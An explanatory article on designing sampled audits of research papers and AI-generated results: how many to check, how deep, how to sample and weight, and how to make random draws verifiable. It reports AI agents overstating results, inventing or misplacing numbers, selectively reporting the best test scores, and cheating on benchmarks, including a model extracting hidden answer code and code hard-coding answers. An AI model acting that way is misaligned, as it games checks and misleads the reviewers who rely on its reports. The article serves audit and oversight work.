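# Sampled audits of research and AI results: how many to check, and what the checks show

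## Why only some results are checked, and what an audit can achieve

In a sampled audit, a reviewer carefully checks some of the items in a collection and uses the results to judge, or to influence, the rest. Journals, conferences and organisations that test AI models have a reason to do this when they receive more papers, benchmark scores and reports than they can verify. The method is much older than this problem. Factories test a few items from each batch before shipping it, tax offices examine a small share of returns, and financial auditors trace a sample of transactions back to the invoices.

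### Submissions and reviewers

Authors now submit many more papers than they did two years ago. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for peer review), received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris (2026) reports these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and adds that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. From October 1, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, which Boboris called a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is a short trial, though, and the cap affects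 only the most prolific authors.

Journal submissions are also rising. The economist Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that the publisher Elsevier received over 4.2 million submissions in 2025, about a fifth more than the 3.5 million it received the year before; for much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year. Elsevier's parent company, RELX, reported growth of over 20% again for the first half of 2026 in its *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). Submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. The company employed 75 people on research integrity worldwide, according to *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), or about one for every 41,000 submissions.

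These totals overstate the number of separate papers, because when authors send a rejected manuscript to another journal, that journal counts it again. AI is also not the only cause of the growth. RELX's chief executive also pointed to growing numbers of researchers and growing research budgets, and expected the rate to ease to the low double digits. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports submissions to journals that use ScholarOne, a manuscript-handling system that Dahl runs. These journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which receive fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at the largest, which receive more than 1,500. One would expect this pattern if authors were aiming low-effort AI-assisted papers at the journals least able to screen them, or if researchers in expanding fields were finding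 new places to publish. Dahl doesn't claim to know which explanation matters more.

The pool of reviewers has grown, but reviewers have become less willing to accept invitations. Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne, says its reviewer pool grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. Editors more than doubled the number of invitations they sent, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's findings by a standards body for publishing. Unless invitations far more than doubled, the number of acceptances stayed about the same. An editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review.

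This decline began well before chatbots could generate papers. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) collects studies from a range of other fields, which mostly agree, with one exception. The recent jump in submissions therefore adds to a long trend of reluctance among reviewers. "Crisis" may still be too strong a word. Silverchair, itself a vendor, remarks that a crisis narrative benefits publishers and vendors, and its report concludes that peer review is "still working: unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain, but working."

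Editors have coped partly by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. On ScholarOne, these desk rejections rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions on submissions rose by 43%. But a desk rejection is based on a quick look, which may be becoming less reliable. Achim describes a study of manuscripts written with the help of language models, in which more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of later publication. The opposite was true of papers that people wrote unaided. If polished prose no longer indicates careful work, editors have to look at the substance, and that takes reviewers' time.

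### Results from AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the findings themselves, but their reports do not always match what they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method for training AI models that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers, without having seen that paper. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the write-ups overstated the results.

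Wrong numbers also appear in finished papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early system that carries out a project from idea to manuscript. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The rest led to seven manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or invented numerical results. Seven manuscripts from one early system are weak evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes, but they show that a system can produce a complete paper around figures that no experiment supports.

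An accurately reported score can still mislead, because a count of completed tasks may include tasks the model completed by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

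### Terms, and an example

A *claim* is one statement that a checker can find right or wrong, such as a reported score or a stated finding. A *result* is one submitted paper, benchmark entry or report, and it may contain many claims. A paper with thirty correct claims and one invented number is one result, and whether it fails depends on how much that number matters.

An *audit* is a careful check of a result or claim against the underlying evidence by someone other than its author. The evidence might be the data, the code, the logs of an experiment or the steps of a proof. Most peer review is less thorough, since a referee usually reads the manuscript and does not rerun the analysis. Liu and colleagues report that the AI conference ICLR collected 76,139 reviews for its 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, or nearly four each. Auditing each submission that many times would take much more work.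 Auditors can also be more or less independent. METR tested Sol as an outside evaluator, but under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

The *audit rate*, written *a*, is the fraction of results that the auditors check. If they check *n* results out of *N*, then

$$a = \frac{n}{N}.$$

A result's *true quality*, *T*, is what a full and correct check would show. Its *reported score*, *S*, is the score a venue uses to accept or rank it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses these letters in a model of a venue whose reviewers check only as many claims as their capacity allows and judge the rest by appearances. In this model, *T* stands for correctness and conceptual novelty in a mathematics paper, and for validity, robustness and generality in an empirical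 one. *T* exists whether or not anyone measures it, but usually nobody does, so the venue has to rely on *S* alone.

From here on, we use one invented example. A venue receives 1,000 results, each with a reported score, and can do only 100 full checks. So *N* = 1,000, *n* = 100 and *a* = 10%. Of the 1,000 results, 180 would fail a full check, but the venue doesn't know this. For now, we assume that a full check always gives the right answer.

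Suppose the venue picks its 100 results at random and removes every one that fails. On average, it will find 18 failures. The other 162 will remain among the 900 unchecked results, with their scores unchanged. The share of failures will drop from 18% to 16.5% (162 of the remaining 982 results). That is a small improvement for 100 full checks, if the purpose was to clean up the collection. Removing every failure by random checking would take close to 1,000 checks, and the venue chose sampling because it could not do that many.

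### Three uses of an audit

A small audit is therefore a poor way to correct individual scores. It can, however, estimate how many results are wrong, help decide whether to accept a particular report, and discourage careless or dishonest work. Each purpose needs a different audit rate, so the venue has to state what the audit is for before anyone can work out what fraction to check.

A random audit can help a venue estimate how far to trust its collection as a whole. If 18 of 100 randomly chosen results fail, a reasonable guess is that about 18% of all 1,000 results in the collection would. The precision of that guess depends mostly on the number of results checked and hardly at all on the fraction. A hundred random checks would give nearly as good an estimate for a collection of 100,000 results, where the audit rate would be 0.1%. Pollsters use samples of similar size for small and large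 countries for the same reason. The venue can use the estimate to decide whether to tighten its rules or warn its readers, but not to identify which results outside the sample would fail.

**Acceptance.** Sometimes one report matters a great deal, for instance when a company will use it to decide whether to release a product. An error rate for the whole venue is then only a starting point, and the reviewer has to check claims in the report itself. Here the fraction checked matters. Suppose a report makes 20 claims and exactly one is false. A reviewer who checks two at random, again 10%, will miss the false claim 90% of the time, and one who checks ten will still miss it half the time. If ten of the 20 claims were false, checking two would expose at least one of them about 76% of the time. A light check can therefore catch a report with many false claims, but a reader who cannot tolerate even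 one needs to check nearly all the claims, or at least nearly all those on which the decision depends.

**Deterrence.** Authors who know that someone may check their work have a reason to take more care over it. This is the only use of an audit that can improve the 900 results nobody checks, because it affects authors before they submit. The audit rate needed depends on what an author gains by cutting corners, how likely a check is to find the fault, and what the consequences are. A one-in-ten chance of an audit could be enough if a serious failure bars an author from the venue for several years, but it could have almost no effect if the author can simply withdraw the paper and send it elsewhere. Authors must also know about the audit in advance for it to deter them, although an audit used only for estimation works just as well if they don't. The threat of a penalty can't directly prevent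 honest mistakes, but it may persuade authors to look for them.

A single audit can serve more than one of these purposes, but each calls for a different use of the 100 checks. A venue that wants to estimate the overall failure rate should check randomly chosen results. If it is mainly worried about one important report, it should spend many hours on that report, though it will learn little about the other 999. For deterrence, it may prefer to check most often where authors have the most to gain from exaggeration, such as the entries at the top of a leaderboard. If those entries fail more often than average, the failure rate among the checked results will be higher than in the whole collection, and the venue will overestimate its problem unless it adjusts for how it chose them.

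## Deciding what one check consists of

To define a check, the venue in the example has to choose what unit to check (a claim, a paper or a lab's whole output), how deeply to check it, and what counts as failing. These choices can change the measured failure rate far more than which 100 results happen to be drawn, so the venue should make them before it draws any.

### The unit

*Into the Unknown* is a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific papers. A language model then judged each of the 135 submissions against about 18 integrity criteria. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the verdicts. Of the 2,376 verdicts on individual criteria, 469 (20%) were failures. A submission failed overall if it failed any criterion, so 84% of submissions failed. The 16% that passed were more than the roughly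 2% expected if failures had fallen at random, because some agents failed much more often than others.

Errors can also have a common source. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited papers by five automated research systems. Papers by one of these, AutoResearchClaw, cited 196 references, three of which matched no publication. All three were the same entry, a real paper under a wrong title, which came from a file that ships with the software. This can be counted as an error in 1.5% of references, an error in 20% of papers (three of 15), or one bug.

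One check should usually cover whatever someone has to decide about. A journal accepts or rejects papers, so it should count papers. A company relying on a single report needs to know about the claims in it, so it should count claims. Where one lab or AI system produced hundreds of results, it may be worth auditing the shared code and data first, since one fix there could correct many of them.

### Four depths

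An auditor can read the text, trace each number to a log or file, rerun the code, or repeat the experiment with new data. The costs below are rough estimates and vary a lot between fields.

| Depth | Rough cost | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Hours of an expert's time | Contradictions, impossible numbers, conclusions that outrun the results | Discarded runs, altered data, anything else the authors left out |
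| Tracing numbers to files | Minutes per number if the files have clear labels, much longer if not | Numbers from the wrong run, or from no run | Errors that the files themselves contain |
| Rerunning the code | The original computing bill, plus the work of getting the code to run | Scores that the code does not produce | Bad data, or a method that differs from the one in the paper |
| Repeating with new data | About as much as the original study | Findings that were flukes or hold only for one dataset | Why the two studies disagree, if they do |

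Rerunning AI-run research may be practical, since an agent's typical project in *Into the Unknown* took between 1.3 and 19.5 hours, depending on the agent. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a careful reader of an AI-written report spends most of the effort tracing claims to their evidence, because logs record which commands the system ran but not which output supports which sentence. They want developers to record a claim's *provenance*, the chain of evidence behind it, and to measure how much work an audit takes.

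### What a manuscript leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested how much logs and code help in detecting flaws when added to the manuscript. They ran two automated research systems on an invented pattern-recognition task and collected examples of four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the experiments that scored best on the test data. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they induced it. A language model then judged whether each case was flawed. The set was balanced, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

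The study also gives F1 scores, which account for both missed flaws and false alarms. The model scored 0.42 with the manuscript alone and 0.81 with the files. On the usual definition of F1, these scores imply that it caught about a third of the flawed cases with the manuscript alone and nearly four-fifths with the files.

The preprint of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes an experiment in which The AI Scientist v2 had to choose one of five candidate experiments to develop or report. The researchers altered the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the change. Someone reading the finished paper would see one good score and nothing about the other four experiments. In two other runs the system reported 100%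 accuracy on a dataset in which a fifth of the test labels were deliberately wrong. It had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

The exact percentages come from one model judging a constructed set of cases, so they don't measure the accuracy of human referees. The size of the gap is more persuasive, because no reader can find a discarded experiment in a paper that omits it.

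### Tracing and rerunning find different faults

Checking a report against its files helps only if the files are right. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, built small research reports from 74 correct scientific programs, each with a results file and a run log, and planted one fault in a copy of each. The report, results and log disagreed somewhere in 49 copies, while in the other 25 Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

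An audit's *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance that it finds a fault when one is present. Tracing had a *d* of zero for Dong's consistent fabrications, so a venue that traced the numbers in all 1,000 of its results would still find none of these fabrications. A language model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, but it also raised some false alarms. Rerunning the code can also expose such a fabrication, since the new output won't match the report.

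A score can also reproduce well when the rest of the paper is wrong, which is why Meng and colleagues' audit has four separate checks:

- **Score verification.** The auditors rerun the submitted code on the task's official evaluator and compare the outcome with the score in the paper.
- **Specification violation.** A language model inspects the code for ways of breaking the task's rules, such as hard-coding answers to known test cases. It does so five times, and three votes are enough to flag a paper.
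- **Reference verification.** A program looks up every reference in scholarly databases, and a language model sorts out near-misses.
- **Method–code alignment.** A language model reads the method section beside the code, again several times with a majority vote. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm is not.

The auditors applied these checks to 75 papers, 15 from each system. A system could do well on one check and badly on another. DeepScientist's scores held up in 11 of 12 papers, but its method sections matched the code in only 5 of 15, and 21% of its references did not exist. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun's score and attributed it to an algorithm with a fast approximate cost model, but the code had no such model and ran the full simulator at every step.

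ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built, came top overall, with 12 of 12 scores, no nonexistent references and 14 of 15 methods matched. They also designed the audit, and they had to adapt the rival systems, some of which were not made for these tasks. The comparison between checks is therefore more useful here than the ranking of systems.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that unsupported numbers in AI-written papers were usually better described as real values in the wrong place than as inventions. Two annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 *Into the Unknown* submissions, of which 211 were reported results (the rest were mostly settings). They traced 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as some other quantity, and six appeared in no available file as the result described. The misplaced values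 therefore made up 89% of the 53 unsupported results, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers.

Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as an average over several. Others reported the baseline's score as the new method's. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number was in a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

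Checking whether a number exists somewhere in the files therefore catches few errors of this kind. In the two samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed such a check. Result files contain so many values that nearly any number will match one. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly, making them certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry.

Their own checker looks at the labels as well. For each number in a paper, it finds every result entry that rounds to the same value. It then compares the set of words around the number, *C*, with the set of words that label the entry, *E*:

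$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

The score *s* is high when the two sets share many words and have few others. The checker repeats the search with up to ten nearby wrong values and certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than all of the wrong values' scores. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, and the checker certified the number. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

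The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those (92%). This is good evidence that a program can do part of the tracing, at least where agents leave complete and readable files. The split between misplaced and missing numbers is less certain, because it comes from one benchmark and both annotators belonged to the research team. The labels also don't show why an agent used the wrong number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the errors to careless record-keeping, but an agent could also use a number from elsewhere because it looks better. In Meng and colleagues' audit, one paper by The AI Scientist v2 claimed a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, while the submitted code scored 22.79.

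### Tolerance for noise

Two honest runs of the same code can give different scores, since many programs use random numbers and some depend on the speed of the machine. A failure rule therefore needs a tolerance. Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and allowed a relative difference of

$$\max\left(1\%,\ \frac{3\sigma}{|\bar{s}|}\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the paper's score can be off by 1%. If the standard deviation is 2, it can be off by 6%. For one task the score included running time, which depends on the hardware, so the auditors left that task out of score verification altogether. That is why its totals are out of 12 papers and not 15.

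Even this rule was arguably too strict in places. Meng and colleagues attribute some of AutoResearchClaw's failures to random variation of 2–3% in a scheduling task. The rerun check in Dong's study, by contrast, was too lenient for some outputs. It used a standard tolerance that includes a small fixed amount, so a result can be wrong by a large factor and still pass if the correct output is smaller than that amount. The check missed four planted faults because the correct outputs were close to zero.

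A tolerance also lets small exaggerations pass, so auditors should look at the direction of the differences as well as their size. Meng and colleagues confirmed 13 cases in which the paper and the rerun measured the same thing but got different values. Nine of the differences were under 5%, small enough to be noise, but the paper reported the better result in all nine. If noise were the only cause and the cases were independent, that would happen about once in 512. Reporting only the best of several runs would produce this pattern without any fabrication.

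### "Could not verify" and the rule for failing

A check can also end without an answer, perhaps because a file is missing or the code won't start. Recording this as "false" would be unfair to many authors. Among the results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker did not certify, annotators could trace an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. Recording it as "passed" would be worse for the audit, because authors could escape it by withholding their files. A venue can avoid both problems by recording these checks as "unresolved" and separately requiring authors to submit their files. If *F* of *n* checked results are false and *U* are unresolved, the failure rate in the sample lies between *F*/*n* and (*F* + *U*)/*n*.

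That range can be wide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims by four automated research systems. They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. They counted a claim as failing if it was either mismatched or unverifiable. For one system and task, all 16 claims about the code were unverifiable and none was a confirmed mismatch, so the failure rate was either 0% or 100%. A language model with web access later took a deeper look at every unverifiable case. Adding up the published counts for all four systems gives 706 checks, and these failure rates:

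| What counts as a failure | First audit | After the deeper look |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mismatch only | 17 (2.4%) | 52 (7.4%) |
| Confirmed mismatch or unverifiable | 215 (30.5%) | 80 (11.3%) |

Most of the 198 unverifiable cases turned out to have support (135), while 35 were mismatches and 28 stayed unresolved. Unverifiable claims were still much more likely to be wrong than typical claims.

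Where judges vote, the number of votes needed is part of the failure rule too. Meng and colleagues found the same trick in papers by three systems, where the code rearranged a table's columns in a way that inflated the score. At least three of the five votes went against the AI-Researcher paper, so it counted as a violation. The DeepScientist paper drew two votes and the ScientistOne paper one, so neither system had a violation. If one vote had been enough, DeepScientist and ScientistOne would each have had one violation, and AutoResearchClaw would have had three instead of none.

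## Drawing the sample

Once the venue has defined a check, it needs a complete list of results to choose its 100 from, because any result missing from the list can't be selected.

### Listing everything eligible

Suppose the list leaves out another 100 results that their authors withdrew after publication, and that half of these would fail. The true failure rate is then 230 out of 1,100, or 21%. A random sample from the list will still give an estimate of about 18%, and a larger sample won't help, since even checking all 1,000 listed results would give 18%. Omissions do little harm if the missing results fail at about the same rate as the rest, but results often go missing for reasons related to whether they would fail.

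Some American states check a random sample of paper ballots by hand after an election, drawing from a *ballot manifest* that lists how many ballots each batch contains. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that manifest errors about as large as the winner's margin can invalidate the audit. Making an accurate manifest can require handling every ballot. In their model of the work, making the manifest takes 95–99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

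As a shortcut, they propose that officials weigh or measure the stacks of ballots to get rough counts, use these to rule out gross errors in the voting machines' counts, and then count a random selection of batches exactly. A venue could similarly take its list from the submission system and look up a random selection of confirmation emails in that list.

Auditors can also allow for omissions without finding them. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, consider an election with 23,000 ballots and a manifest that lists only 22,371. The auditors draw random numbers from 1 to 23,000. If a number corresponds to one of the 629 unlisted ballots, or to a listed ballot that isn't where it should be, they count it as a vote for the losing candidates. Bañuelos and Stark prove that this makes the audit at least as strict as it would be with a perfect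 manifest. The auditors need only an upper limit on the total number of ballots.

In the example, the venue would draw from 1,100 numbers and count every missing result as a failure. On average, it would get a failure rate of 25%, which is too high, but an overestimate is the safer error. The upper end of the range for "unresolved" checks is based on the same pessimistic assumption.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

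In a *simple random sample* of 100, every result has the same 10% chance of selection, and every combination of 100 results is equally likely. In a *stratified sample*, the venue divides the results into groups and draws at random within each, often at different rates. In a targeted audit, the venue picks the results that look riskiest.

Suppose a checklist flags 200 of the 1,000 results as risky, perhaps because their logs are incomplete or their scores are surprisingly high. Unknown to the venue, half of the flagged results (100) would fail, and so would a tenth of the other 800 (80).

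If the audit uses all 100 checks on flagged results, it will find about 50 failures, compared with 18 in a simple random sample. But it can't apply that 50% failure rate to the whole collection, because the checklist flagged results that seemed different from the rest. Doing so would give an estimate of 500 failures when there are only 180. Checking only flagged results provides no information about the other 800, which could include no failures or hundreds.

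Now suppose the venue checks 50 results from each group. It should find 25 failures among the flagged results and five among the others. The raw failure rate, 30 out of 100, is still misleading, because the venue checked one in four flagged results but only one in 16 of the rest. Each flagged result in the sample has to stand for four results, and each of the others for 16:

$$\frac{25 \times 4 + 5 \times 16}{1{,}000} = \frac{180}{1{,}000} = 18\%.$$

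The general rule is to weight each checked result by the inverse of its selection probability. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting result *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the result fails and 0 if it passes, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A failing result with a one-in-16 chance of selection counts as 16 failures if it is selected, so on average it counts as one. Statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average even if the flags don't predict failure, because the weights depend only on the selection probabilities. The venue must know those probabilities, and none of them can be zero.

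The table compares different ways of dividing the 100 checks. About 95% of estimates should differ from the true rate by no more than the margin of error.

| Flagged results checked | Other results checked | Failures found, on average | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 (simple random sample) | About 80 | 18 | ±7.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 18 | ±6.5 |
| 30 | 70 | 22 | ±6.3 |
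| 50 | 50 | 30 | ±6.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 42 | ±10.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | No estimate for the whole collection |

The even split finds 12 more failures than a simple random sample and gives about as precise an estimate. Shifting more checks to flagged results finds more failures but makes the estimate less precise. With 80 flagged results and 20 others, each of those 20 represents 40 results, so one extra failure among them raises the estimate by four points. The estimate is most precise when the venue divides its checks in proportion to each group's size times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* is the group's failure rate. Here that means checking about 29 flagged results and 71 others, though the venue would have to guess the rates beforehand.

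Targeting can't remove all the failures either. If the venue uses every check on flagged results and removes the 50 failures it finds, 130 of the remaining 950 results (14%) would still fail.

Tax authorities face the same trade-off. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay. It also audits returns that look suspicious to collect unpaid tax, but leaves these audits out of the estimate. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

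Purely random selection found $12.7 million in underpaid tax, while selecting the returns with the highest predicted underpayments found $43.6 million. But when the researchers used a statistical model to extend the targeted findings to all returns, their estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%, even though the model accounted for differences between returns.

They also tested a compromise that sorts returns into risk groups, samples the riskier groups more heavily and weights each return by the inverse of its selection probability. One version found $40.5 million, and its average error was under 1%. But individual estimates varied more than with random selection, which is a real drawback for an agency that has to publish an estimate every year. Their standard deviation was 24.5% of the true value, compared with 14.7% for random selection.

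### Reusing checks that nobody drew at random

A venue may already have checked some results for other reasons. Suppose it investigated 40 of its 1,000 results after readers complained. It can't calculate the selection probabilities for those 40, because it doesn't know how likely each was to draw a complaint. The simplest solution is to give each of the 40 a weight of one, so that it represents only itself, and draw a random sample from the other 960.

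Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, offer a way to get more out of the old checks. Their method adds new cases and drops some old ones until the sample is as balanced as the budget allows. Let *Z* = 1 mean that the auditor checks a result, *X* its reported outcome and *Y* its background characteristics, such as its field. The aim is that

$$\Pr(Z=1 \mid X, Y) = \Pr(Z=1 \mid Y),$$

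so that among results with similar backgrounds, the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reported outcome.

This balances only what the venue can observe. If readers complained because they knew something that isn't reflected in the score or the field, the old cases will still fail more often than the results they represent. Boeschoten and colleagues acknowledge that with an inherited sample, the method may depend on having the right background variables, a problem that a fresh random draw avoids.

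### Fixing the results before the draw

Authors who learn that their result is in the sample can tidy its logs or repair its code before the auditor arrives. The sample would then look better than the 900 unsampled results. A venue that draws the sample privately can also cheat, by redrawing until it likes the outcome. A 10% sample misses ten particular results about 35% of the time, so sparing all ten would take about three draws on average.

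The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) guards against both kinds of cheating. On the tenth day after an election, counties upload their ballot manifests and, where the voting system can export it, the machines' record of every ballot. They also upload a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that would change if the file were changed.

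On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting where randomly chosen audience members roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times, once for each digit of a number called the *seed*. A published program converts the seed into a list of ballots to check, and anyone with the seed and the manifests can repeat the calculation. According to the Colorado Secretary of State, clerks counted ballots for the 2025 election until November 14, and the draw took place on November 17. Georgia also uses dice. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin audits in 20 counties.

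The order matters because anyone who knew the seed and could still edit the list could move a result out of a selected position. A research venue could follow the same steps at little cost:

1. Close submissions, and require authors to submit a hash of their code, data and logs.
2. Publish the numbered list of results, the hashes, any risk groups and the number of checks planned for each group.
3. Announce which future public event, such as a particular lottery draw, will supply the seed.
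4. After the event, run the published program and ask the selected authors for files that match their hashes.

A venue that doesn't want to reveal its risk flags could publish a hash of those too, and disclose the flags after the draw.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since submission. An author who invented the logs before submitting them would still pass this check. To prevent this, someone other than the author has to record the evidence as the work happens.

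Cankaya's draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes such a system for a much harder case, in which rival states such as the US and China agree to limit how they develop and use AI. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI. Inspectors would attach devices to a data centre's network cables. These devices would hash the traffic entering and leaving the AI machines and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data.

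Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and challenge the operator to produce the data behind them. The operator would load the data into an isolated computing facility on its own site. There, at least three sets of computers from different suppliers would compare the data with the hashes, rerun the computation and release only a brief verdict. Inspectors could recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheated would have to evade future checks as well as present ones.

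The system penalizes missing evidence more harshly than a fair audit of ordinary papers could. An operator who can't produce data that matches the hash fails outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault. A venue that required hashes at submission could also be stricter, since an author who submitted a hash must once have had the file. It would still need to allow for accidents, such as a failed disk.

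Cankaya's system also depends on a complete list. A computation that bypasses the network devices produces no hash, so a random sample cannot select it. The draft therefore adds guards, cabling inspections and optional tests for unreported data in the machines' memory. It was published to invite criticism, and important parts of the design still have to be built and tested.

### When signs of quality become cheap to produce

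Targeting works only while the flags separate weak results from strong ones. If a checklist flags papers with few supporting experiments, authors can use AI to add experiments, whether or not they are sound. Suppose the flags in the example no longer predicted failure, so that 18% of both groups failed. The even split would then turn up 18 failures, the same as a simple random sample, but with a larger margin of error (±8.5 points instead of ±7.1).

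Achim analyses a similar problem in a mathematical model of peer review. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor can see only its *scope*, meaning how extensive and ambitious it is. The editor sets a depth of review for each level of scope, and authors value deeper review because it can establish their work as reliable. Strong researchers can distinguish themselves by taking on broad projects as long as weaker researchers find these too costly to imitate. A weak researcher will stick to a modest project if

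$$v_H - v_L \le c_H - c_L,$$

where $v_H$ and $v_L$ are the values to that researcher of submitting the broad and the modest project, given the review each receives, and $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of producing them.

Suppose the broad project brings a weak researcher five more units of benefit but takes eight more units of effort, so the researcher won't imitate strong ones by choosing it. If AI cuts the extra effort to two units, imitation becomes worthwhile. The editor can demand more scope, but then reviewers have more to read. Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for the broad project would eventually exhaust any finite supply of reviewers' time. Otherwise, the editor has to treat strong and weak work more alike.

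Once research is easy enough to produce, making it easier still can't increase how much knowledge a fixed amount of reviewing verifies, and may reduce it. Reviewers in the model volunteer more time when their time contributes more, so they may also review less. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge. The loss therefore comes from the editor having poorer information about quality, and would occur even if the number of researchers stayed the same.

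This result is theoretical and doesn't show whether science has reached the point where the decline begins. Authors in the model also want scrutiny, whereas authors facing an audit with penalties may want to avoid it, so the precise results on review depth don't apply to audits. The reasoning about imitation still applies, because a weak author has the same motive to look strong. This account fits the evidence that polished prose is no longer associated with eventual publication in AI-assisted manuscripts.

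In Achim's model, preliminary information that authors can't manipulate becomes more valuable as production gets cheaper. This favours choosing what to audit based on flags that are hard to fake, such as gaps in logs recorded by an independent system, rather than on a paper's length or polish.

### Testing the targeting rule

A venue that checks only flagged results can't tell whether its flags work. It will find that half of the flagged results fail, but it would find the same whether the 800 unflagged results contained 80 failures or 400. To tell the difference, it has to check some unflagged results at random. In the even split, 50 such checks would find about five failures in the first case and 25 in the second.

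With a smaller reserve, the venue can detect only a large problem. If it checks ten unflagged results after their failure rate has risen from 10% to 30%, it will find three failures on average instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. If it checks ten every month and combines the findings, it is more likely to notice the change.

Random checks also help when the venue learns its targeting rule from past audits. If those audits covered only flagged results, they will contain few examples of failures the rule missed. The IRS uses its random audits to develop the model that selects suspicious returns. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error in the estimated average underpayment from 16.4% to 6.1%. The amount of tax found fell from $43.6 million to $41.3 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

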